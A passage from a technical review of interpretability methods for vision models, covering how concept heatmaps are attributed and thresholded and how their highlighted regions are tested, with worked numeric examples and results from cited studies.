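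This result justifies using the traced patches to interpret a feature, but "causal" is too strong. The insertion test shows that a few patches on a blank image are enough to bring back much of the feature. It does not establish that those patches were responsible in the full photograph, where other patches might have had the same effect. In the follow-up, Kim and colleagues rename the method "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation", report that it "generally outperforms" activation ranking, and say they do not claim formal causal identification.

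The estimate that about 14% of features in layer 22 fire in a different place from their cause is also uncertain. Even if the 100 features inspected were a random sample, finding 14 would fit a true share of roughly 9% to 22%. But Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct activations from small groups of features before larger ones. Its first features therefore tend to be the most general, and more specialised ones could be non-local more or less often.

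They also counted by eye and mention an automatic criterion as future work. One option is to measure the share of the attribution that falls inside the concept map's thresholded region, averaged over a feature's prototype images. A low share would indicate a non-local feature, and a researcher could calculate the share for every feature in the dictionary.

### Concepts that fire next to the object

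*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) provides independent evidence that the problem is common. In a vision transformer of the DINO family, it found concepts that fire on patches away from an object but stop firing when the object is removed from the image. For many ImageNet classes, one of these "Elsewhere" concepts was among the few most important for classification.

These concepts also show that an attribution map should supplement the concept map rather than replace it. For a rabbit's "Elsewhere" concept, the attribution map highlights the rabbit, because hiding the rabbit removes the concept. Viewers will call the concept "rabbit" if they see only this map, or "background" if they see only the concept map. They need both maps to reach the study's interpretation, which is that the concept represents places that are not the rabbit in an image that contains one.

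Features of the class token have no concept map, so only tracing can locate them. Kim and colleagues traced one such feature to green areas throughout the scene and labelled it "Green Image". Gu and colleagues calculate the gradient of a class-token feature with respect to each patch vector in the second-to-last layer. They keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the sum of the gradient lengths. If five patches have gradient lengths of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, they keep the first two.

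This route is shorter than CaFE's because it stops one layer before the end of the network instead of continuing to the input. The patch vectors it selects have already exchanged information through all the earlier layers, so the selected patches may not be where the visual evidence is. Gu and colleagues use the patches mainly to decide where to edit the representation, and for that purpose the vectors matter more than the pixels.

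### Disagreement, noise and cost

Different attribution methods can produce very different maps of the same score. SmoothGrad put 8.7% of ProtoTree's parts on the background, while PRP put 0.5% there. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues compared maps of a ResNet50's class predictions on 752 images. Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model, scoring 0.128 against 0.022 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. But guided backpropagation's maps were far more stable under small random changes to the image, scoring 0.112 against Grad-CAM's 0.757, where lower is better.

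No method is best in every setting. AttnLRP was best for autoencoder features in CLIP, and integrated gradients was best when Kim and colleagues traced concepts between layers of a ResNet50. SmoothGrad narrowly beat PRP for ProtoPNet with a VGG19. Researchers should therefore run deletion and insertion tests on their own network and concepts and choose the method that does best. Xu-Darme and colleagues excluded guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, because earlier work had found that its maps can change little when the network's weights are randomised.

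Noise mostly affects plain gradients. Fel and colleagues note that a gradient describes the network only in a tiny neighbourhood of the image, and in large vision models it can vary erratically from pixel to pixel. Averaging over noisy copies or along a path reduces the noise but requires several backward passes. Relevance propagation needs only one, though its special rules slow it down. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' tests, PRP took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten copies.

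Tracing takes little compute for a few figures and a manageable amount for a whole dictionary. Tracing 16 prototype images for each of 24,576 features takes about 393,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the total equals about 1.2 million forward passes, or roughly one scan of ImageNet. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would multiply this by 50.

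Occlusion covers one patch at a time and measures how the features change. An image with 256 patches takes 256 forward passes, but each pass recomputes every feature in the layer. For one image and thousands of features, this can take less compute than running a separate backward pass for each feature. However, occlusion misses evidence that several patches can each supply, because covering one leaves the others visible.

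## Choosing the threshold

A heatmap gives every part of a photograph a score, and a threshold turns it into a mask of the parts that score high enough. The threshold determines the mask's border and whether the mask contains anything at all. Researchers set the threshold using the image itself, a whole dataset or regions that people have outlined, and some show a colour scale instead. Each rule depends on an assumption about the concept, and the picture is misleading when that assumption is false.

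### Cut-offs taken from one image

ICE thresholds each map at half of its own range, which makes sense if the concept is present in part of the image and absent from the rest. A prototype image usually meets that condition because it ranks near the top for the concept, but an arbitrary image may not. For example, the concept is nearly absent from map C, but the map still got a mask of one cell.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* gives the example of a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. In the vision version of Llama 3.2, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlight the dog, although the picture contains no person. A cut-off based on the range of values in the "person" map would outline the dog as a person.

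ProtoPNet thresholds the enlarged map at its 95th percentile, which marks about 5% of the pixels in every image. This suits a concept that always occupies a small patch of about the same size, such as a bird's beak, but it cannot show that one image contains more of the concept than another.

A percentile threshold also fails when many pixels have the same value. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature fires on one patch of a 14 × 14 grid. After bilinear enlargement, at most about 2% of the pixels are above zero, so the 95th percentile is zero. Every pixel is at or above zero, so the mask covers the whole photograph. ProtoPNet avoids this problem because its similarities are positive everywhere and are rarely equal.

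A single cut-off for all images does not depend on each map's range. The table shows how many of the 16 cells each rule marks.

| Rule | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the map's own range | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 95th percentile within the image | about 5% of pixels | about 5% of pixels, if no values tie | about 5% of pixels |
| One cut-off at 4 for all images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One cut-off at 1.5 for all images | 4 | 12 | 0 |

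The common cut-off correctly leaves C empty. Whether B should also be empty depends on whether a weak, widespread response counts as detecting the concept, and the maps alone are not enough to decide this.

### One cut-off per concept over a dataset

Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' five-step method for matching channels with human-labelled concepts, uses a large image collection called Broden to set one cut-off for each channel. Broden merges several labelled datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. People outlined most of the objects and parts, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

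1. Run every image through the network and record the activation of each channel at every cell.

2. For each channel k, find the cut-off T_k that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all cells of all images.

3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label map by bilinear interpolation, with the values anchored at the centres of the cells' receptive fields.

4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map is at least T_k. This is the channel's mask.

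5. Compare the channel's masks with the labelled regions of every concept, and give the channel the label that fits best.

With 50,000 images and a 7 × 7 grid, a channel has 2,450,000 activations, and 12,250 of them lie above the cut-off. Each image has 49 cells, so these activations come from between 250 and 12,250 images. At least three quarters of the images therefore have an empty mask at grid resolution, whereas the half-range rule leaves no mask empty.

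The drawback is that this method treats every concept as equally common. A channel that responds to sky and one that responds to fire hydrants both get 12,250 cells, although sky takes up far more area in photographs overall. The sky channel's masks will therefore cover only the most sky-like patches of sky, while the hydrant channel's masks may also cover red postboxes.

Sparse-autoencoder features often fire too rarely for this rule to work. In CFM, about 12 of 8,192 features fire on each patch, so the average feature fires on about 0.15% of patches. The top 0.5% of its activations would include many zeros, so the cut-off would be zero and step 4 would keep every pixel. Taking the percentile over only the non-zero activations avoids this.

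### Intersection over union and the 0.04 criterion

To measure how well a channel's masks fit a concept, Bau and colleagues use *intersection over union* (IoU). It is the number of pixels that lie in both the mask and the labelled region, divided by the number that lie in either. They add up both counts over the dataset before dividing:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the channel's mask in one image, L is the labelled region, and the sums run over the images with a label of the same kind as the concept.

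Suppose a common cut-off of 4 marks three cells in map A, and a person has outlined an ear that covers two of those cells and one other. The overlap is 2 cells and the union is 4, so the IoU for this image is 0.5. Now suppose the images for maps B and C also contain ears, each covering two cells, but their masks are empty. The overlap stays at 2 and the union grows to 8, so the IoU over the three images is 0.25. A low IoU can therefore mean the masks have the wrong outline or the channel misses many examples.

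Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticizes this threshold as "surprisingly low" and unexplained in the original paper, where even the best example channels reach an IoU of only about 0.3. It also notes that a single concept can have many detectors, with up to 37 channels of one ResNet matched to "airplane".

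Part of the explanation is that small masks limit the IoU. The overlap cannot be larger than the mask, and the union cannot be smaller than the labelled region, so the IoU cannot exceed the mask's area divided by the region's area. Eleven colour names share all the pixels in Broden, so a colour covers 9% of them on average. If the masks cover 0.5% of all pixels, the IoU for a colour of average size cannot exceed 0.5 / 9, or about 0.055, even if every marked pixel is correct. For a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, it cannot reach 0.04.

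The IoU criterion of 0.04 is also well above chance. A mask that covers a random 0.5% of the pixels has an expected IoU below 0.005 with any concept, less than an eighth of the criterion. Chance still affects the results somewhat, because the method picks the best of more than a thousand labels for each channel.

A label that passes the 0.04 IoU threshold can still describe its channel poorly. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied Network Dissection to the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes. The best labels had an average IoU of 0.05. On average, a channel's marked area covered only 15% of the region with its label, and only 14% of the marked area lay inside that region, so most of what such a channel labelled "bed" highlights would not be a bed.

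Bau and colleagues defend the criterion for the narrower purpose of comparing networks. When they changed it, the number of detectors changed in every network, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same. This result doesn't support naming a single channel based on a score just above 0.04.

### Cutting before or after the enlargement

Network Dissection enlarges the map and then applies the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, apply the same threshold to the small grid and then enlarge the resulting yes/no map. To save time, they drop the anchoring at receptive-field centres. They also choose the best channel for each concept on one set of images and score it on another.

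The order changes the size of the mask. Take a grid with 56-pixel cells, a cut-off of 4 and one active cell with zeros around it. Under bilinear enlargement, the widths through the middle of the mask are:

| Value of the active cell | Enlarge, then cut | Cut, then enlarge and keep values of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 pixels | 56 pixels |
| 8 | 56 pixels | 56 pixels |
| 16 | 84 pixels | 56 pixels |

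Thresholding the grid before enlarging it gives a cell that barely passes as much space as one with four times the cut-off value. Enlarging first makes a cell's width grow with its strength, which looks natural but can mislead, because the cell with value 16 does not draw on a wider area of the photograph than the cell with value 5. Thresholding first shows the grid's resolution more accurately, while enlarging first gives smoother outlines. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge first when they draw masks for a figure.

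They cut first in their experiments because they wanted a fair comparison with combinations of channels. For each concept, they learn one weight per channel from images in which people have outlined the concept:

mask value = σ( w_1 · [A_1 > T_1] + w_2 · [A_2 > T_2] + … )

Each bracket is 1 where that channel exceeds its own cut-off and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The final mask keeps the cells where this value is above 0.5, meaning the weighted sum is above zero. If two channels have weights 1.5 and −2, a cell where only the first exceeds its cut-off is in the mask, but a cell where both do is not.

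On average, combinations of channels outlined concepts better than the best single channel, and for some colours they did up to four times as well. Performance peaked with 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A poor mask may therefore come from the concept direction, in which case no threshold will fix it.

### Fitting the cut-off to labelled regions

With labelled images, researchers can try many cut-offs and keep the one whose masks best match the labels. That cut-off may work less well on images unlike the labelled ones. Researchers also need separate images for testing, because testing on the images used to choose the cut-off will overestimate how well the masks find the concept.

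This has distorted a neighbouring field, which locates objects using networks trained only on image-level labels. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, observed that researchers had tuned such methods on images with the objects outlined, though the task is supposed to do without outlines. They gave every method the same small set of outlined images for tuning and scored each one at its best cut-off. Under these conditions, the five most recent methods made no major improvement over class activation mapping, the older method they were meant to replace.

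A fixed cut-off can favour one method because of how its values are spread. Squaring every value in map A leaves the order of the cells unchanged, but the values become 64, 25, 25 and 4. Half the maximum is now 32, so the mask shrinks from three cells to one. Two heatmaps that rank the pixels identically can therefore get different localisation scores. A fair comparison requires either the best cut-off for each method or an average over all cut-offs.

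### What a lower cut-off adds

La Rosa and colleagues examined the activations that Network Dissection discards. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, uses k-means clustering to divide a channel's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, it searches for the combination of up to three labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey", that best fits the cells in that range.

The lowest range was mostly uninformative. In 93% of the 128 channels inspected, its label was a combination of colours or very general concepts, and the same few combinations recurred across channels. In untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind, so the search returns them when the activations don't correspond to a recognisable concept. The share of such labels fell to 37% in the second range, 1% in the third and zero in the top two.

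A channel's middle activation ranges also correspond to concepts, often different from the concept at its highest activations. One channel responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose, while another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. In channels whose activations cannot be negative, the weaker activations tended to lie around the objects that the stronger ones covered. Lowering a heatmap's threshold can therefore extend the mask from the object to its surroundings, and a viewer may mistake the larger mask for a more complete outline of the object.

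La Rosa and colleagues also kept the method's search but lowered its single cut-off in steps, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the cut-off fell, colour labels became more common and object labels rarer. The researchers conclude that channels respond to different concepts at different activation strengths. They reject the idea that the labels changed only because larger masks fit larger regions, since colours and objects have similar average areas.

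That rebuttal is incomplete, because IoU adds up the pixels of the whole dataset. How often a concept occurs therefore matters as much as its area in one image. In Broden, the average colour appears in 59,250 images and the average object in 491. If there are 60,000 images and the object fills a tenth of each image it appears in, it covers about 0.08% of all pixels, against 9% for a colour. The highest IoU that each could reach is then:

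| Concept | Share of all pixels | Masks cover 0.5% | Masks cover 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average object | 0.08% | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Average colour | 9% | 0.055 | 0.45 |

The best match for a large mask almost has to be a colour, while a small mask can match an object best, so some of the shift from objects to colours would occur even if the channel's meaning did not change with strength.

In a second comparison, La Rosa and colleagues applied ranges of the same size to the weakest non-zero activations and got a different mix of labels than they did for the strongest. The masks were the same size, so mask size can't explain the difference, and the strength of the activation must matter as well.

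To find out whether the network uses the lower ranges, they set the activations in one range to zero and counted how many predictions changed:

| Activations set to zero | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

The effects are very similar across the ranges, and even the lowest range affects the prediction, so a mask of only the strongest cells omits activity that the prediction depends on. The ranges contain very different numbers of activations, so the table does not compare the influence of a single weak cell with that of a single strong one.

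### Reliable signal in the high tail

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* seems to point the other way. It studies concept vectors in transformers, using images and texts in which people have marked where each concept occurs. For each concept, it compares the activations of tokens inside the marked regions with those of tokens from samples without the concept. (In an image, a token is a patch.)

The two groups overlap heavily. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside the marked regions had activations above the 98th percentile of the other group. But most images with the concept had at least one token above that level, so a few very strong tokens are better evidence that the concept is present than the bulk of the region's tokens.

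The study turns this into a detector that finds the strongest token in an image and reports the concept if it passes a cut-off. It chooses the cut-off for each concept on one set of labelled images and tests it on another. The measure is the F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most of the images with the concept and raises few false alarms. With Llama's vision model, the results were:

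| How the detector scores an image | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest token | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Class token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the activations inside the marked regions exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold detected more of the genuine tokens but also produced more false positives.

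The study explains the strong tail by the way attention works. Consider an attention head in which patches attend to each other according to how strongly both carry a concept. If s_i is the activation of patch i, the head changes it to

new s_i = s_i + λ (a_i1 s_1 + a_i2 s_2 + …)

The weights a_ij add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j), and λ and γ are positive constants. Suppose six patches have activation 0, one has 1 and one has 2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The activations become about 0.38, 1.68 and 3.09. The gap between the two lower levels grows by 31% and the gap between the two higher levels by 40%, so the strongest patch stands out more from the rest. After many such steps, attention concentrates on the most extreme patches and the relative differences shrink again, but real networks have too few layers for this to happen. The calculation assumes that a few patches start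 out stronger, and the theory does not explain why they do.

### Whether the two findings conflict

La Rosa and colleagues studied which labels fit each range of a channel's activations and whether the range affects the prediction, while *The SuperActivator Mechanism* examines which activations reveal that one known concept is present. A moderate activation can be poor evidence for "dog" but still carry information that the network uses about the grass around the dog, so both findings can be true of the same network.

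The cut-offs are also closer than they look, because Network Dissection's 0.5% is a share of all patches, while the 10% is a share of only the patches inside the concept's regions. If a concept covers 5% of all patches in a dataset, the top 10% of the activations inside its regions also make up 0.5% of all patches. For a concept that covers 1% of patches, they make up only 0.1%, so a fixed 0.5% would include too many patches.

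Some disagreement remains over whether weak activations are noise. La Rosa and colleagues studied single channels of convolutional networks, while the other study examined directions in transformers, most of them fitted to a named concept. Neither study applied both analyses to the same concept directions, so the disagreement could come from the networks or from how the directions were chosen. Even within the transformer study, sparse-autoencoder features were an exception, because they detected concepts about equally well across a wide range of cut-offs. The study suggests that training for sparsity had already removed much of the weak activity.

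A good cut-off for detecting a concept makes a poor outline of it. If only the top 10% of the activations inside a concept's regions pass, nine out of ten of its patches stay dark in the heatmap. A viewer may conclude that the concept is "dog's nose" because the strongest patches happen to lie there. An outline needs a lower cut-off, which is safest in images that have already passed the stricter one.

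### Scaling against reference images

A heatmap can show weak and strong responses on the same scale if the ends of the scale come from other images. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) do this in *Visual-TCAV* for concepts a user defines with example photographs, such as 30 pictures of striped things. The concept direction is the average activation on the examples minus the average on random images. To set the scale, they summarise each example's concept map by its contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. For map A this is 118 / 20 = 5.9, far above the ordinary mean of 1.25, because squaring gives strong cells more weight.

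The upper end u of the scale is the median of these numbers over the examples, and the lower end ℓ is the same median over the negative images. A concept value x then becomes

(x − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

with anything below ℓ set to 0 and anything above u set to 1.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) finds concepts automatically, using a language model to suggest them and a segmentation model to outline them. It averages the activations of the outlined examples, computes the concept map of that average, and divides every new map by the largest value in the average's map, capping the result at 1. The scale starts at zero, so there is no minimum to subtract.

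Suppose the upper end is 6 under both methods and the lower end in Visual-TCAV is 1. The cells of the three maps then get these values:

| Cell | Own range | Visual-TCAV | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, value 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, value 5 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| A, value 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| B, value 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| B, value 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| C, value 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |

Cells with equal activation now look the same in every image, and the bright square in C disappears. Subtracting the lower end also hides the weak response that a concept direction has to almost any photograph. ConEx shows this response as a faint tint.

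The examples determine what counts as full strength. If they are all close-ups, the heatmap for an ordinary photograph of the same object may look pale. For a concept without a name, the prototype images can serve as the examples and random images as the negatives, but then the most extreme images in the pool set the scale. A random sample of the images in which the concept is active would be more representative.

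A reference scale does not provide a cut-off. To measure how much a concept matters, Elisha and colleagues blank out the region where its map is above the mean and record how far the class probability falls. A cut-off at each map's own mean marks four cells in A, twelve in B and one in C. C gets a mask again, although the scaled values show that the concept is practically absent from it.

### A colour scale instead of a cut-off

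Akpudo and colleagues argue in *TraNCE* that picking a threshold introduces human bias, and that hard masks make concepts look ambiguous or duplicated. They instead color the whole image, using red for strong activation, blue for moderate and grey for weak. Weak regions stay visible, so a viewer can see a concept's activation fade gradually around an object.

Somebody still has to choose the value at which red turns into blue, and a viewer will read that change of colour as a border. The colour scale also needs two ends, and if these are set separately for each image, map C will have a red cell.

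The colour rule in TraNCE can rank cells in the wrong order. It multiplies each value by a Bessel function of that value, a wave that starts at 1 and swings above and below zero. With the simplest Bessel function, the product rises only until the value reaches about 1.26. For the values 0, 2, 5 and 8 in map A, it gives 0, 0.45, −0.89 and 1.37, so a cell with a strong response of 5 ranks below a cell with none. The rule preserves the order of the cells only if the software first rescales the map to small values. A plain colour scale that goes steadily from light to dark preserves the order without this rescaling.

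TraNCE's accuracy and consistency scores compare the predictions reproduced from its concepts with the original network's predictions. They don't test the colouring, so the case for colour scales depends on the argument that they hide less.

### Which rule for which purpose

No single threshold suits every use of a heatmap. The choice depends first on whether the viewer already knows the concept is present in the image, because rules based on a single image assume it is.

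| Purpose of the picture | Suitable rule | What to print with it |
|---|---|---|
| Point to the strongest part of a prototype image | Half of the map's own range | The largest raw value |
| Decide whether the concept is present in an image | One high cut-off per concept, fitted to labelled images or set as a percentile over the dataset | The cut-off and the share of images that pass |
| Outline the whole region in an image that has passed | A lower cut-off for the same concept, fitted to outlined regions if there are any | Both cut-offs |
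| Compare the strength of a concept between images | A steady colour scale with ends from reference images | The raw values at both ends |
| Find out what weak activations respond to | Several ranges, each with its own images | The limits of each range |
| Compare two ways of drawing heatmaps | The best cut-off for each, chosen on separate images, or an average over all cut-offs | The score at each cut-off |
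| Remove the region and measure the effect | The same share of pixels in every image | The share removed |

Selecting a fixed share of pixels can't show how much of a concept an image contains, but it helps in a removal experiment because every mask removes the same share of the image. If one mask covers 75% of the image and another 6%, as in B and C, removing the larger area will probably change the model's output more, whatever that area contains.

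If a figure has room for one extra detail, drawing the outline at two thresholds is more useful than using a finer colour scale. If the outlines nearly coincide, the exact threshold hardly matters. If the outline at the lower threshold includes half the background, viewers know not to treat it as the edge of the concept.

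## Testing whether the highlighted region is right

A well-chosen threshold gives a heatmap a clean outline, but the outline can still surround pixels that have little to do with the concept. The checks below each catch a different error and run roughly from least to most demanding. Blanking part of the image requires only the network and the image, while comparing the image with annotated parts requires labelled photographs. Influence on the prediction comes last because a correctly placed mask does not establish it.

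### Blanking the outside of the mask, then the inside

A viewer who sees a mask assumes that the pixels inside it activated the concept and that the rest of the image hardly mattered. Blanking out parts of the image tests both assumptions.

1. Compute the concept score of the intact image.

2. Replace every pixel outside the mask with a neutral fill, run the altered image through the network and compute the score again.

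3. Restore the image, replace the pixels inside the mask instead, and compute the score once more.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random regions of the same size and average the results.

For an NMF concept, the software has to keep the concept directions fixed while it solves for the new amounts, because running the factorisation again would produce different concepts.

Take map A, whose mask is an L-shaped region covering 18.75% of the image and whose concept score is 1.25. Suppose the test gives these invented scores:

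| Image | Concept score | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.25 | 100% |
| Only the mask visible | 1.00 | 80% |
| Only a random region of the same size visible | 0.10 | 8% |
| Mask blanked | 0.20 | 16% |
| Random region of the same size blanked | 1.10 | 88% |

This mask passes the test because keeping only the region it covers preserves 80% of the score, ten times as much as keeping a random region, and removing that region leaves only 16%. The comparison with random regions is needed because large masks pass too easily. Map B's mask covers 75% of the image, so keeping it would preserve most of the score of almost any concept.

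Other results point to different problems:

| Only the mask visible | Mask blanked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays high | Score falls | The mask contains the evidence |
| Score falls | Score stays high | The evidence is elsewhere, as with the "Despair" feature that fired on the floor |
| Score falls | Score falls | The region matters only together with something outside it, as with an open mouth that counts only in a roaring face |
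| Score stays high | Score stays high | The image contains the same evidence twice, or the score reacts to very little |

The result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that different alterations of an image give different measurements. In their experiments they pasted in patches from a blurred copy of the image, which removes texture but keeps the colours. A blurred lawn is still green, so a concept for green would survive blurring, and a correct mask would seem to fail. A grey fill removes the colour but adds sharp edges. If both fills lead to the same conclusion, neither fill is likely to have caused it.

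The outline of the mask can also affect the score, since a grey image with an ear-shaped window may score higher for "ear" whatever the window contains. Filling the same window with texture from another photograph shows how much of the score comes from the shape alone.

Deletion and insertion tests apply the idea behind blanking to a whole ranking of pixels, and the spatial misalignment benchmark searches for the most damaging change outside the box. Blanking is cruder than either, but it tests exactly the region the viewer sees.

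In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on CUB, the standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They blurred the body part that a concept names, such as the beak for a concept about beak shape, and compared the fall in the concept score with the fall after blurring a random region or an unrelated part.

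They tested two concept bottleneck models. One takes each concept score from the single 33 × 33 pixel patch where the concept is strongest. The other, a concept embedding model, also passes an internal vector for each concept to its classifier. The average falls were as follows, with the last two columns calculated from the differences that Saralajew and colleagues report:

| Model | Named part blurred | Random region blurred | Unrelated part blurred |
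|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based model | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

The two models use different score scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. The patch-based model's score falls much more when the named part is blurred than when a random region is, but blurring an unrelated part still causes a fall about two thirds as large as blurring the named part. The concept embedding model's scores hardly change whichever region is blurred. Yet blurring the named part changed its predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a person comparing the concept scores before and after could not see why the prediction changed.

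### Randomising the weights

A heatmap can look convincing because it traces the objects in the photograph, whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the attribution maps from before and after. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned.

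"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, block by block from the output down to the input. Maps made with plain gradients or Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps made with guided backpropagation stayed the same however many blocks were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

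Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. The bird was still visible in their heatmaps after several blocks had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which keeps the shape of the picture in the map. Comparing absolute values also made the maps seem similar, but the signs had changed, and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A pixel whose contribution moves from 4 to −4 looks identical in a map of absolute values, so the comparison has to be numerical and keep the signs.

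In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels cannot explain what the network learned about the labels.

For concept heatmaps, the randomisation test should start at the concept's own layer rather than at the output, because a concept map depends only on the layers up to that one and randomising later layers leaves it unchanged. The test should also compare the maps before rescaling, because rescaling stretches even a faint map from a random network over the full colour range, as it did with map C.

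Later work showed that the test is less decisive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, so a map that reflects what the network uses has to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Guided backpropagation's earlier failure may therefore have come partly from images in which the maps for a trained and an untrained network had the same object to highlight.

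Binder and colleagues found that the test can rank methods in the wrong order. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did poorly on it. But when the researchers replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred patches, they found that these methods identified what the prediction depended on much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did.

Noise does well on a test of whether a heatmap is sensitive to the model's weights. A map of random noise changes completely each time, so it appears maximally sensitive although it contains no information. Gradients in deep networks behave partly like noise.

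Another reason is that an accurate map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect any layer above them, whether or not that layer's weights are random. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If a unit receives equally many strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least five times as large, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem the chance that the weak ones contribute more through random weights is at most about 6%. In ResNets, skip connections also carry activations past a randomised layer unchanged.

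Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to establish whether randomising has any effect. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its transformer's maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The result supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights, since noise would also have passed the test.

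Randomisation can also test the concepts themselves. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The autoencoders' features had automated interpretability scores close to those from a trained model. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

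Both results concern language models, so they are only a warning for image concepts. La Rosa and colleagues' untrained image networks mostly produced labels for colours and very general concepts, which suggests that the difference may be easier to see in images. One can check this with little effort by extracting a few concepts from an untrained copy of the network and drawing their prototype images.

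### Comparing the region with annotated parts

Where people have marked the parts of an object, researchers can measure how often a concept's strongest point lies on the right one. Saralajew and colleagues did this for the patch-based model. Neighbouring cells of its feature map are 8 pixels apart, and each cell sees a patch 33 pixels wide. Counting from 0, the cell in row u and column v is therefore centred on the pixel

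x = 16 + 8v, y = 16 + 8u

This calculation is called *backprojection*. It is exact here because no cell can draw on anything outside its patch.

For each concept, they measured the distance from the centre of the strongest cell to the annotated point for the named part. They counted a hit if the distance was below 15% of the image's width, about 34 pixels. The paper's text describes this as a share of the bird's bounding-box diagonal, but its formula divides by the image width of 224 pixels. For example, if the strongest cell is in row 5 and column 10, its centre is at x = 96 and y = 56. A beak marked at x = 115 and y = 75 is 27 pixels away and counts as a hit, while a tail marked at x = 180 and y = 150 is 126 pixels away and counts as a miss.

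They trained the model twice. With labels by species, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, set by majority vote. With labels by image, each photograph has the labels that one annotator gave it. The hit rates were:

| Part | Labels by species | Labels by image |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

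A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a point placed at random would hit a given part about 7% of the time. With labels assigned by species, even the wing and body concepts mostly peaked on the head. Saralajew and colleagues explain that the head is the best clue to the species, which determines every label. With labels assigned by image, the hit rate was about chance for tails and lower for legs.

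These rates probably flatter the model, because they include only cases in which it correctly predicted the concept and the part was visible.

Another measure, the *inside-activation ratio*, is the share of a heatmap's total value that lies within the annotated region, so it needs no threshold. If a person's outline in map A covers cells with values 8, 5 and 0, the ratio is 13 / 20 = 0.65. In map C, an outline around the strongest cell and two others gives 0.4 / 1.7, or about 0.24. The strongest cell lies inside the outline in both maps, so a test that checks only the peak would score them equally.

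Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, report this ratio for one bird species, the indigo bunting. They compared a concept that fits the bird, "a blue-gray body", with one that doesn't, "a red face":

| Measure | "A blue-gray body" | "A red face" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest cell inside the bird | 96.7% of images | 1.7% of images |
| Inside-activation ratio | 0.507 | 0.031 |
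| Intersection over union, top 10% of cells | 0.423 | 0.019 |

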